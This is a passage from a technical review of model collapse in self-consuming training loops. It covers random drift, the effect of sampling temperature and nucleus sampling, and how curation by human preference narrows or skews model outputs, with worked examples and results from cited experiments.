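The proof assumes that each model fits its data exactly and that no outside data enters the loop. Borkar shows that if an outside source supplies even a small fraction of each round's data, the model's distribution keeps fluctuating around that source's distribution instead of collapsing.

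### The same process in population genetics

Geneticists worked out this mathematics about a century ago for populations in which no gene variant has an advantage. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population has n copies of a gene, and each copy in the next generation comes from a randomly chosen copy in the present one. Variants spread or disappear by chance, which geneticists call genetic drift. The binomial rule is the same if we replace gene copies with training items and variants with traits. Yoon, Hu and colleagues pointed out the parallel for language models in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), and Riis proved that the parallel is exact for a model that stores only word frequencies.

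At least one trained network has behaved this way. Benati, Londei and colleagues (*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, 2025) derived a formula for how long a loop takes to lose the first of its possible outputs. They then trained a small network to predict sequences that moved among 30 states and retrained it each round on 100,000 of its own samples. Across 100 repetitions with different random seeds, the first state disappeared after 310.5 rounds on average, and the spread of times was statistically indistinguishable from the formula's prediction for pure drift.

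Other networks depart consistently from drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, ran several kinds of network through the same loop and compared them against known true frequencies. Two sequence-generating networks smoothed their data, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. An image network instead concentrated on its most common outputs.

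The image network began with thirty kinds of handwritten digits, the ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses. In each round, Gilestro trained a fresh copy only on digits that the previous copy had drawn, and a separate classifier counted the kinds that remained. After fifteen rounds, only one kind was left. To keep all thirty, the network needed about 10% real digits in each round, whereas a simulation of exact copying needed about 5% to keep most of its variety. Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one adjustable setting to the Wright–Fisher model, either a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. In the slope test, smoothing lowers the slope below 1 and sharpening raises it above 1.

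One of the smoothing networks was the same broad type as the one that matched pure drift. They may have behaved differently because their tasks differed. With only 30 states and 100,000 samples, most states appear in the training data thousands of times, and a network is unlikely to generate states that don't appear there.

Large language models depart from random drift more clearly. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write 2,100 texts per round into a shared pool. Every round, they retrained each model from its original weights on the whole pool. In five rounds, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand words to 78. Two runs with different random seeds changed in almost exactly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.993, where 1 means identical. Under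 pure drift, the changes in separate runs would be unrelated, so their similarity would average about zero. The paper therefore describes a systematic shift and very little drift in the sense used here, despite its title.

### When the random draws are not independent

Drift is slow because each round's sampling errors are independent of the last round's. A flaw in the sampling software can make them correlated. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied loops in which vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, generated each round's text from one fixed random seed. Every request in every round therefore received the same sequence of random numbers. Training made the tokens that had been chosen by chance more likely, and the same random numbers favored them again in the next round, so they were chosen even more often.

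Liu and Han measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. In seven models from five families, the replayed seed reduced this fraction to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three rounds. When every request had its own seed, the fraction stayed at or above 0.98. In one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, it fell from 0.98 to 0.15 under the replayed seed, but ended at 0.95 when the shared seed changed from round to round.

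With independent seeds, five of the eight models in the study changed slowly, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their four-word sequences stayed varied, and sampling noise alone does not explain this. The settings also penalised words that a text had already used. This steadily made common words less likely, so even the five slow loops did not test random drift alone.

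The finding casts doubt on some earlier reports of rapid collapse. Liu and Han examined the data released from one peer-reviewed experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model and found about as much repetition as a shared seed would produce. Researchers measuring drift therefore need to check first that the draws are fresh.

### Model collapse and the dispute over it

Shumailov and colleagues brought the resampling chain to a wide audience, using it as their simplest model of collapse. They released the work in 2023, and *Nature* published it in July 2024. They reported "irreversible defects" in language models, in image-generating networks and in mixtures of bell curves. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) recounts that they traced the damage to three sources of error: a finite sample misses things, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution,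 and training may fail to find the best fit. Random drift comes from the first source alone.

Their language-model experiment was less dramatic than its reputation. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a very small model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models did generate text that the original would never have generated. Whether that counts as collapse depends on which of the term's eight meanings one uses.

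The same ambiguity has led researchers to read one graph in opposite ways. In an image experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error score doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the term only for error that grows without limit, and cites the graph as evidence that collapse is avoidable.

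Two results about the repeatedly refitted bell curve appear to conflict, but both are true. Suresh and colleagues proved that in every run the curve's width shrinks towards zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size, and its centre settles. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance from the original curve grows for ever. These results are compatible because the expected variance never changes, so as most runs narrow, a dwindling number of ever wider curves keeps the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by the single run, because a developer trains only one sequence of models. That is the right choice for drift, since the average share would show no change.

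The more serious objection from Schaeffer and colleagues is that old web text stays available, so the results for full replacement do not carry over to pretraining. They add that even under full replacement, collapse would be extraordinarily slow at web scale. They say the time to total collapse is proportional to the number of items, n, multiplied by the entropy, a measure of the data's initial variety. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. The formula overstates the time when there are many kinds of item, because a standard result in genetics caps the mean at about 2n rounds. But 2n is still two quadrillion, so total collapse of the web's text is not a practical concern.

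That reassurance does not extend to rare items, which can disappear before total collapse. The time to total collapse depends on the size of the dataset, but the loss of a rare item depends on how many copies of it there are. If each round's data replaces the last, a fact that appears five times in a quadrillion tokens has roughly a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect real models to lose some rare content and particular subgroups to be harmed disproportionately, though they consider it unknown how much will be lost and how fast.

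Loops that fine-tune a product can also be much smaller and faster than pretraining. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If a developer worked at that pace and replaced all its training data with 400 new answers each round, the expected variety p(1 − p) would halve in 277 rounds, or about two months, even with perfect copying and no preference for any style.

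## Models whose outputs are sharper than their training data

A larger dataset slows random drift, but it does not stop a model from systematically overproducing whatever is already common in its data. Such a model's outputs are sharper than the data, with common outputs becoming more common and rare ones rarer. Developers often sharpen outputs on purpose by lowering a setting called temperature.

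### Temperature as a feedback function

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Before the program picks a token, it applies a temperature, T, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, which makes the text more predictable, while higher ones shift it towards the less likely tokens.

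With two possible outputs, the feedback function is

f(x) = x^(1/T) / [x^(1/T) + (1 − x)^(1/T)].

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds, x/(1 − x), to the power 1/T, so it multiplies their logarithm by 1/T. Near an even split, the log odds are about four times the deviation from 50%, so sampling multiplies the deviation by about 1/T too. The slope at 50% is therefore 1/T, which is above 1 when T is below 1.

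Suppose the assistant that uses lists 55% of the time copies its data perfectly, but the developer samples its answers at T = 0.8. The odds of a list rise from 1.22 to 1.22^1.25, or 1.29, so 56.2% of answers now use lists. Under replacement, the exponents multiply, so ten rounds raise the original odds to the power 1.25^10, about 9.3. The share of answers with lists is then 87%, and after 15 rounds it is 99.7%. Under accumulation, a small deviation from 50% doubles only when the dataset becomes 16 times as large, and the share reaches 87% after the dataset has grown about 12,000-fold.

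| Temperature | Slope at 50% | Share after 10 rounds of replacement, from 55% | Dataset growth that doubles a small deviation under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 50.5% | None: the deviation shrinks |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | None: no average change |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 58% | about 520,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 64% | 512-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 87% | 16-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 99.9% | 5-fold |

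Temperatures above 1 can also skew a model away from human answers. If people use lists 90% of the time, a retraining loop at a temperature of 1.25 moves the share of answers with lists from 90% toward 50%. Only a temperature of 1 leaves every starting share unchanged.

### Three temperature regimes

Marchi and colleagues add temperature to their version of the urn recursion for many outputs. Let θ(k) be the list of shares when the dataset has k items, and let τ be the temperature function. The shares follow the stochastic approximation

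θ(k+1) = θ(k) + [τ(θ(k)) − θ(k) + ε(k) + noise]/(k+1).

The new term, ε(k), is the effect of the model's failure to learn its data exactly. The theorems still rely on the assumption that the model fits its data to within a small error, δ.

The proof rescales the shares of any group of outputs to add up to 1 and tracks the gap between the largest and smallest shares. If the shares are unequal and none is zero, a temperature below 1 always widens this gap and one above 1 always narrows it. Learning errors can stop this change only where the effect of temperature is weak.

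The loop loses the original proportions whether T is below or above 1. Below T = 1, most outputs' shares approach zero with high probability, and as δ shrinks to zero, almost any starting point leads to a single output taking over. Above T = 1, the shares in any group become nearly equal unless at least one gets stuck near zero, which is less likely with a larger initial dataset.

At T = 1, the expected shares change only through learning errors. If those errors average zero whatever has happened so far, the shares drift only a limited distance, as in the Pólya urn. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system, in which no force restores the original state after a disturbance. Suppose every model writes lists 1 percentage point more often than they appear in its training data. In a copying loop, the share of lists rises by 2.3 points each time the dataset grows tenfold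 and keeps rising until it nears 100%. In a loop with a slope of 0.6, the same error moves the fixed point by 2.5 points and has no further effect.

The theorems describe the eventual outcome, not how quickly it arrives. They cover T = 0.95, where a small deviation doubles only after the dataset has grown 520,000-fold. Learning errors can also matter more than such a mild temperature. When the share of lists is 55%, T = 0.95 raises their share among new answers by only about 0.3 points, and a model that slightly underproduces lists could cancel that. Marchi and colleagues predict that the web will eventually become useless for training unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models. The theorems support this only for a web that gets almost all its new text from models, and perhaps only after an impractically long time.

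When a model has many possible outputs, sampling at a temperature below 1 does not always make the more common trait more common. Suppose a model answers with a list 55% of the time and a paragraph 45% of the time. Lists have 11 possible openings, each with a probability of 5%, while paragraphs always start with the same opening. Sampling the opening at T = 0.8 reduces the share of lists to 41%, because the lower temperature raises the probability of the single most likely opening. The 1/T slope applies to a trait only if the model's probability is divided in the same way among the outputs with the trait as among those without it.

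Experiments confirm that accumulation does not prevent sharpening. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, trained a small network on a random sequence that moved among ten states. They started with 20,000 symbols and added 5,000 more, sampled at T = 0.7, in each round. Over 5,000 rounds, the network's sequences became steadily more deterministic. They also trained a small language model on novels. Its error on other books hardly rose at T = 1, but rose about 90 times as fast per round at T = 0.7. They tried no temperature between 0.8 and 1, so predictions for milder sharpening rest on the theory.

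### Always giving the likeliest label

As the temperature approaches zero, the feedback function approaches a step function, which turns any share above 50% into 100% and any share below 50% into 0%. A classifier that always gives the most likely label has the same effect on every set of inputs it cannot tell apart. In the earlier example with twice as many nurses as doctors, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83% if the newly labelled pictures make up half of the next dataset. If they replace the old dataset entirely, the share reaches 100% in one round.

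This classifier is correct for 67% of the pictures when it calls everyone a nurse, whereas labelling a random two-thirds of them nurses would be correct for only 56%. A developer who optimises for accuracy will choose the rule that amplifies the skew. Accuracy conflicts with matching the proportions in the training labels only when the input leaves real doubt. If a name badge in the picture settles the question, a good classifier will follow the badge, and the proportions in the old labels will matter little.

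### When outputs behave like samples

Taori and Hashimoto asked how far a skew can grow when people keep supplying some of the labels. Each round of their loop adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples to the dataset. The inputs always come from the same source, so only the labels can change.

Their condition for stability is that outputs behave like samples from the training data. They call a training method uniformly faithful, with error δ, if the expected share of a trait in the model's labels is within δ of its share in the training data, whatever labels that data contains. (An earlier version of the paper called this consistent calibration.) If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the model's skew relative to human labels never exceeds

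(m + k)/m · δ.

To derive the bound, suppose the dataset settles at a skew of B. The model's labels then have a skew of at most B + δ and make up k/(m + k) of each new batch, while the human labels have no skew. In the worst case, the dataset stays at B only if B = (B + δ) · k/(m + k), which gives B = kδ/m. Adding the model's own error δ gives the bound, (1 + k/m)δ. The multiplier 1 + k/m is 2 if the model labels half of the new data and 5 if it labels 80%.

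The bound can be close to the actual skew. With two possible outputs, sampling at T = 0.8 never changes either output's share by more than about 5 percentage points, so when the model supplies 80% of the labels, the bound is 25 points. If people use lists 55% of the time, the model in this loop eventually uses them 78% of the time, a skew of 23 points.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. The model supplied either half or 80% of the new labels in the two image tasks, and 80% in the language task. The first task was to classify small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 percentage points when it supplied half of the new labels and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively.

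This classifier gave only its most likely label, yet it behaved much like a sampler. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal about classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. Such a classifier memorises the mixed labels in ambiguous regions, so it labels new inputs there in similar proportions. When Taori and Hashimoto held the training set at 50,000 pictures, so that δ could not shrink, the skew grew more and came closer to the bound.

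The second task was to label who was doing what in a photograph, and the researchers chose activities for which about 70% of the people in the data were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when half the labels came from the model and 97% when 80% did. In activities where men were the majority, the model's labels moved toward men. The bound is useless here because doubling the initial error of 20 points already takes the share past 100%. Most of the skew was present before any feedback, since the first model accounts for 20 of the final 25 or 27 points.

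In the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, using two ways of generating text. Beam search approximates choosing the most likely output, here by keeping the ten most likely partial texts at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.9. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The human average was 0.1. The beam-search result exceeded the estimated bound, which is not guaranteed to hold for methods that fail the faithfulness condition. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, further from the 23% in the human data, so amplification can make a model less toxic.

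Taori and Hashimoto then tried to make beam search behave more like sampling by training GPT-2 five times as long, until it overfitted its data. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, and growth over the 13 rounds fell from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold. However, the model's perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, its outputs became less coherent, and 25% of their five-word sequences appeared in the training data, up from 11%. Nucleus sampling achieved a lower count without these problems, so overfitting makes sense only for a system that cannot sample.

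### Tests on newer language models

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that were already old. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared six ways of generating text, using GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. In each round, they reset the model to its original weights and trained it only on continuations written by the previous round's model. The table shows scores for variety within a text; human text scores 88.8.

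| Method | GPT-2, start → round 9 | SmolLM2, start → round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 87.4 → 47.4 |
| 50 likeliest tokens only | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Beam search | 16.8 → 10.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Likeliest token only | 1.0 → 0.7 | 7.0 → 3.0 |

The damage at T = 0.9 is much greater than expected from the two-output formula, in which a slope of 1.11 multiplies a small deviation by only 2.6 in nine rounds. One likely reason is that temperature acts on every token, and a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely.

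Sharpening can also come from training. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. In theory, a model that trains on exact samples from its own distribution has no tendency to change on average, because the average training step goes in the direction that would increase the total probability of all possible answers, and no direction can increase that total, which is always 1.

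Even so, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, while its accuracy hardly changed. Sumit and colleagues traced the fall to two ordinary choices. They had trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model toward that answer, and used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. Training once per answer raised the entropy kept in each round from 79.5% to 94.4%, and switching off nucleus sampling instead raised it to 85.6%. With both changes the entropy stayed level, though the researchers ran that combination only once.

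The two-output case shows why nucleus sampling can be harmless at first. With p = 0.95, it leaves any share between 5% and 95% unchanged, so the slope there is 1. Once one output's share exceeds 95%, it discards the other. In the Qwen3 experiment, the most likely token already had a probability of at least 95% at 73% of steps, and this rose to 90% after five rounds.

### Errors that flatten the output

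Some learning errors make a model's outputs less sharp than its training data. In the experiment by Drayson and colleagues, GPT-2's output with plain sampling became more varied than human text, but also incoherent. Its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100, while SmolLM2's fell only from 91 to 84. *DiffSampling* (2025) cites the possible explanation that a language model learns a mixture of the true distribution and a smoother one, because it must avoid giving zero probability to anything that might occur. On this view, mild truncation or a slightly low temperature corrects the extra smoothness.

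The slopes of training and sampling multiply, so if training shrinks a small deviation from an even split to 90% of its size, sampling at T = 0.9 restores it and the overall slope is 1. The temperature that best reproduces the training data therefore depends on the model. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tested a small Qwen model at four temperatures. The model's biographies were closest to human ones at 0.6 and 0.9, and further away at 1.2, but their vocabulary was about as varied as in human biographies only at 0.9. So a temperature that matches one property of human text may sharpen another.

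### Where real systems sharpen

Chat systems now rarely use the most extreme methods. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing, and usually set p between 0.9 and 0.95 in nucleus sampling. The beam-search results are therefore a poor guide to chat assistants, though likeliest-answer labelling is still relevant wherever a program tags or classifies data. Milder methods also remove rare content from generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperatures and small values of p among the settings that do this.

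A larger source of narrowing may be post-training, the stage that turns a model of general text into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at several stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final reasoning version kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the final version without written reasoning kept 34%. Versions post-trained only with reinforcement learning, without the imitation and preference stages, kept 93%.

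Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. Counting distinct words would not have revealed the loss, because the vocabulary was at least as varied as before.

Post-training may narrow the outputs of larger models more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that diversity rose with size among the Qwen and Llama models before post-training and fell with size afterwards. Training on more post-training examples reduced diversity further.

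Narrow output amplifies a skew only if it enters the next training set. If a developer instead resets to the same original model each round and post-trains it on the same human-written examples, every version will be equally narrow, and the slope will be zero because the previous version has no influence. Even when narrowed answers are reused, the narrowing need not be permanent. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of its diversity when it learned to imitate 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Its developers then trained the other version, starting from that narrowed model, on examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

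*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the narrowing to annotators' preference for familiar text. That preference would sharpen the training data even if the model sampled at a temperature of 1.

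## Selection of outputs by human preference

A low temperature favours outputs that are already common, whereas human selection can also favour a rare output, because people may pick it whenever it appears. People's picks already end up in public training data. The image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model trains on such picks round after round.

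### The curation update

In each round, the model offers menus of K outputs, all drawn independently. A person picks one output from each menu, and the next model trains only on the picks. Ferbach and colleagues describe the choice with Luce's rule, which comes from mathematical psychology. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much people like it. The chance that a person picks x from a menu is

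e^(c·r(x)) / [the sum of e^(c·r) over all K outputs on the menu].

The sharpness, c, measures how reliably people pick the output with the higher reward. When they choose between two outputs (K = 2), the selection rule is the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the chance of picking each one depends only on the reward gap between them. With a gap of 0.1 and a sharpness of 1, people pick the higher-reward output 52.5% of the time.

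The update follows from counting the ways in which x can win. The first output on the menu is x with probability p(x), and x then has some chance of beating the K − 1 others. The same is true of each of the K positions, so the probability of x among the picks is

p′(x) = p(x) · H(x), where H(x) = K · E[e^(c·r(x)) / (e^(c·r(x)) + the same term for each of K − 1 random rivals)].

H(x) is the selection advantage of x. Outputs with an H above 1 become more common, and those with an H below 1 become rarer. When K is very large, a menu closely matches the model's output distribution, and H(x) approaches e^(c·r(x)) divided by the average of e^(c·r) over all outputs.

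Suppose one output has 1% of the probability and a reward 0.1 higher than that of every other output. With very large K and a sharpness of 1, each round multiplies its odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Its odds start at 1 to 99, so they become even after ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 rounds.

With K = 2, selection has no effect when both outputs on the menu are of the same kind. If q is the chance of picking the better-liked kind from a mixed pair, the feedback function is

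f(x) = x² + 2q · x(1 − x) = x + (2q − 1) · x(1 − x).

The output now takes about twice as many rounds to take over. Its share is 49% after 93 rounds and passes half in round 94. The table shows how many rounds an output needs to go from 1% to more than half.

| Reward gap (sharpness 1) | Picks of the better-liked output from mixed pairs | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 94 | 62 | 46 |
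| 0.41 | 60% | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The only fixed points for the slope test are 0% and 100%. For a gap of 0.1 and very large K, the slope is 1.105 at 0% and 0.905 at 100%, so any starting share above zero grows to 100%. The majority urn had an unstable point at 50% that protected whichever colour was ahead, but curation with a fixed preference has no such point to protect the more common output.

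Chance can still eliminate the better-liked output while it is rare. If the developer saves 400 picks per round, a 1% share is four copies. All descendants of those four copies disappear in about 44% of runs when K is very large and about two-thirds when K = 2, as calculated with the methods used earlier for rare items. With 10,000 picks per round, a 1% share is 100 copies, and their descendants almost never all disappear.

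Accumulation greatly slows the effect of curation. In the earlier example, lists started at 55% of answers, and users picked the list in 60% of mixed pairs. If each round's data replaces the previous data, lists reach 91% of answers after ten rounds. If new data is added to the old instead, they reach 90% only when the dataset has grown about 22,000-fold.

### What the loop maximises

Ferbach and colleagues proved that curation raises the average reward until it can go no higher. Let r* be the highest reward among the original model's outputs, and let the sharpness be 1. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

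[(K − 1)/K] · Var(e^r) / e^(r*).

The rise can therefore stop only when the variance is zero, meaning all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the original model gives the top-reward outputs positive probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in their original relative proportions.

So the loop eventually removes all outputs except those with the highest reward, but it keeps the original proportions among outputs that tie. If formal and casual answers are equally popular and the original model wrote three formal answers for every casual one, the final model will too, apart from drift. At least in this idealised form, where each model exactly copies the picks, the loop also cannot produce an output better than the best the original model could produce.

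The result also links curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model to give higher-scoring answers. When K is very large, t rounds of curation produce the same distribution as one run of RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model.

### Alignment or amplification of a rater skew

The theorem holds for any reward that describes people's picks, whether or not anyone would endorse the result. When nearly everyone wants the same thing, the loop produces what a developer would hope for, and it seems fair to call that alignment. For example, if raters prefer working programs to ones that crash, and care about nothing else, the final model will write every kind of working program that the original could write.

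When the choice is a matter of taste, representative raters cannot by themselves prevent amplification, because curation turns a slight average preference into a uniform output. If users choose the list in 52.5% of pairs where only one output is a list, repeated retraining on the preferred outputs still ends with a model that produces only lists. That is 47.5 percentage points above the rate at which users choose them, even if the raters are a perfect sample of the users.

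Unrepresentative raters add a second skew, because the loop then maximises the wrong group's reward. Ferbach and colleagues cite Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of ratings of generated images. According to its documentation, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Developers trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to filter the LAION-Aesthetics image datasets, so a small group's taste helped select a much larger body of training data.

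A reward can also favour a trait that is not part of its definition. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures with their model and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds, as the theorem predicts. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward does not single out any class, yet the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A developer who filters for "quality" with an automatic score could cause the same shift without noticing.

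Mixing in real pictures prevented most of it. When selected pictures made up one-third of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. In the list example, a little human data keeps paragraphs from disappearing, but keeping the skew small takes far more. Suppose people writing their own answers use lists half the time, and users pick lists from 60% of mixed pairs. If human answers are half of each round's data, the share of lists in the training data settles at 55%. It settles at 68% with 20% human answers, 79% with 10%, and 98% with 1%.

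In this two-output example, the loop can settle in only one place, however small the human share. General guarantees are weaker. Zhao, Fu and Pham proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) that the loop converges to a single limit from any start if the share of reference data, meaning real data or the original model's output, is above 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for K = 2 and 75% for K = 4. They also found that any positive share can be enough when K is very large. The requirement for finite K comes from their method of proof, and they leave open what happens below it.

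### Preferences that follow the model's output

The discussion so far has assumed that people's tastes stay fixed. But people may come to like what they often see, and experiments have found that users' opinions shift when they write with biased assistants. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which preferences and outputs change together.

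Each output in their model has a list of features, and people's current preference is a list of weights on those features. The reward is the match between the two lists, calculated as their dot product. After each round, the preference moves a set fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

When the model trains only on selected outputs, it can end up producing any one output exclusively. If it produces only cats and people's preference has moved entirely to cats, neither will change again, and the same holds for planes or anything else. The exception is two outputs with identical features. People cannot distinguish them, so the model can keep producing both in any proportion.

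Suppose there are two styles, lists and paragraphs, with no features in common, that K is very large, and that preferences have fully adapted to the output. The reward of each style then equals its share, so at 55% lists the reward gap is 0.1. Near an even split, one round multiplies a small deviation by 1 + c/2, which is above 1 at any sharpness. The style that starts with the larger share therefore wins. By the end people prefer it because it was common, so their satisfaction is not evidence that it was the better style.

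Wei and colleagues proved that an output locks in if it starts with enough of the probability and people's preference starts close enough to its features. For categories with no features in common, very large K and all but the mildest sharpness, the proof requires the winning category to start with more than 87.5% of the probability. The preference, a vector of length at most 1, must also start within 0.25 of that category's features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they cover only cases where one category already dominates.

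Enough reference data gives the loop a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. The proof again applies only when nearly all the training data is reference data. Selected outputs can make up at most 0.28% of the training data at a sharpness of 1, and less than one part in ten billion at a sharpness of 5.

The two-style case suggests that the true requirement is much milder. If the reference data is evenly split and selected outputs make up a share η of the training data, the slope at the even split is η(1 + c/2) once preferences have caught up, where c is the sharpness. There is a single equilibrium as long as this slope is below 1, so η can be as high as 67% at a sharpness of 1 and 29% at a sharpness of 5. This limit does not depend on how quickly preferences change. Above it, the outcome again depends on the starting point. With a sharpness of 5 and equal amounts of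 selected and reference data, the loop settles at about 73% lists or 73% paragraphs.

### Experiments with planes, cats and sports news

Wei and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-10 with a sharpness of 5. Their image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round, and simulated users selected 5,000 of them. When the simulated users initially preferred only planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With a second type of image generator, planes made up 58% to 59% of the output after ten rounds in each of three runs with different random seeds. In a test with GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news texts on four topics, an initial preference for sports raised the share of sports texts to more than 90% in ten rounds.

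Reference data limited the growth of the bias, as expected. With half real pictures, the share of planes levelled off at around 50%, close to the 55% that the update equation gives for a perfect learner. With 90% real pictures, the classes stayed nearly equal whether the initial preference was for planes or cats.

These runs are weaker evidence about changing preferences than they seem. In the main experiments, the preference moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round, so after 20 rounds it still gave 82% of its weight to the starting preference. The setup was therefore close to the fixed-preference loop of Ferbach and colleagues. The two runs with 90% real pictures also still had different preferences, so they had not reached a shared equilibrium. A run in which the preference moved 30% of the way each round is a better test. The preference first spread out over the initially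 balanced output, which weakened selection. Planes still became dominant, and the preference then returned to them.

The balance of classes shifted more slowly than the theory predicts. At a sharpness of 5, a perfect learner would produce 94% planes after one round. At a sharpness of 1, planes would pass half of its output in three rounds, but in the experiment the classes stayed close to balanced for all 20. Wei and colleagues note that real networks do not exactly match their training data, and each round included only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The round counts in the earlier table may therefore be much too low for real networks, especially when preferences are weak.

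They also asked which real pictures to add to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output or more, despite a preference for planes. An equal mix of all ten classes failed when it made up half of the training data, leaving the four classes at 5.9% to 7.7%. A mix made almost entirely of the four classes kept them at 8.4% to 11.3% with only a third of the data. An equal mix could meet the goal at 80% of the data, but at about one and a half times the assumed cost of collection.

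### Raters who disagree

Outputs can lose variety even when raters disagree. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to the reward r of each output, to represent differences between raters and inconsistency in each rater's judgments. Without reference data, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest average e^r over that variation. If lists and paragraphs tie exactly on this average, their shares have no tendency to change, but if either has even a slight advantage, it eventually makes up all the outputs.

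This version draws the variation separately for every output on a menu, so it cannot represent a person who always prefers paragraphs. Wei and colleagues define a loop with separate groups of users but leave its behaviour an open question. In a simple case, the outcome depends on the size of the menu.

Suppose 70% of raters pick a list whenever the menu has one, and the other 30% always pick a paragraph if they can. With K = 2 outputs per menu, paragraphs win 30% of mixed pairs, so they eventually disappear. With very large K, almost every menu contains both styles, so nearly every rater gets their preferred style and lists settle at about 70% of the output. When paragraphs are rare, the fraction of menus containing one is about K times their share of the output, and they win 30% of those menus. Their share is therefore multiplied by about 0.3K each round, so they survive if K is at least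 4. Paragraphs settle at about 12% of the output with K = 4 and 29% with K = 10.

In general, a minority's favourite survives such a loop if the minority's share of raters is larger than 1/K, where K is the number of outputs on the menu. If raters chose less consistently, the menu would have to be larger. So a larger menu speeds up the takeover when raters agree, but can protect a minority when they do not. Pairwise comparison, the cheapest way to collect preferences, is the worst choice for preserving a split in taste.

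### Malicious raters

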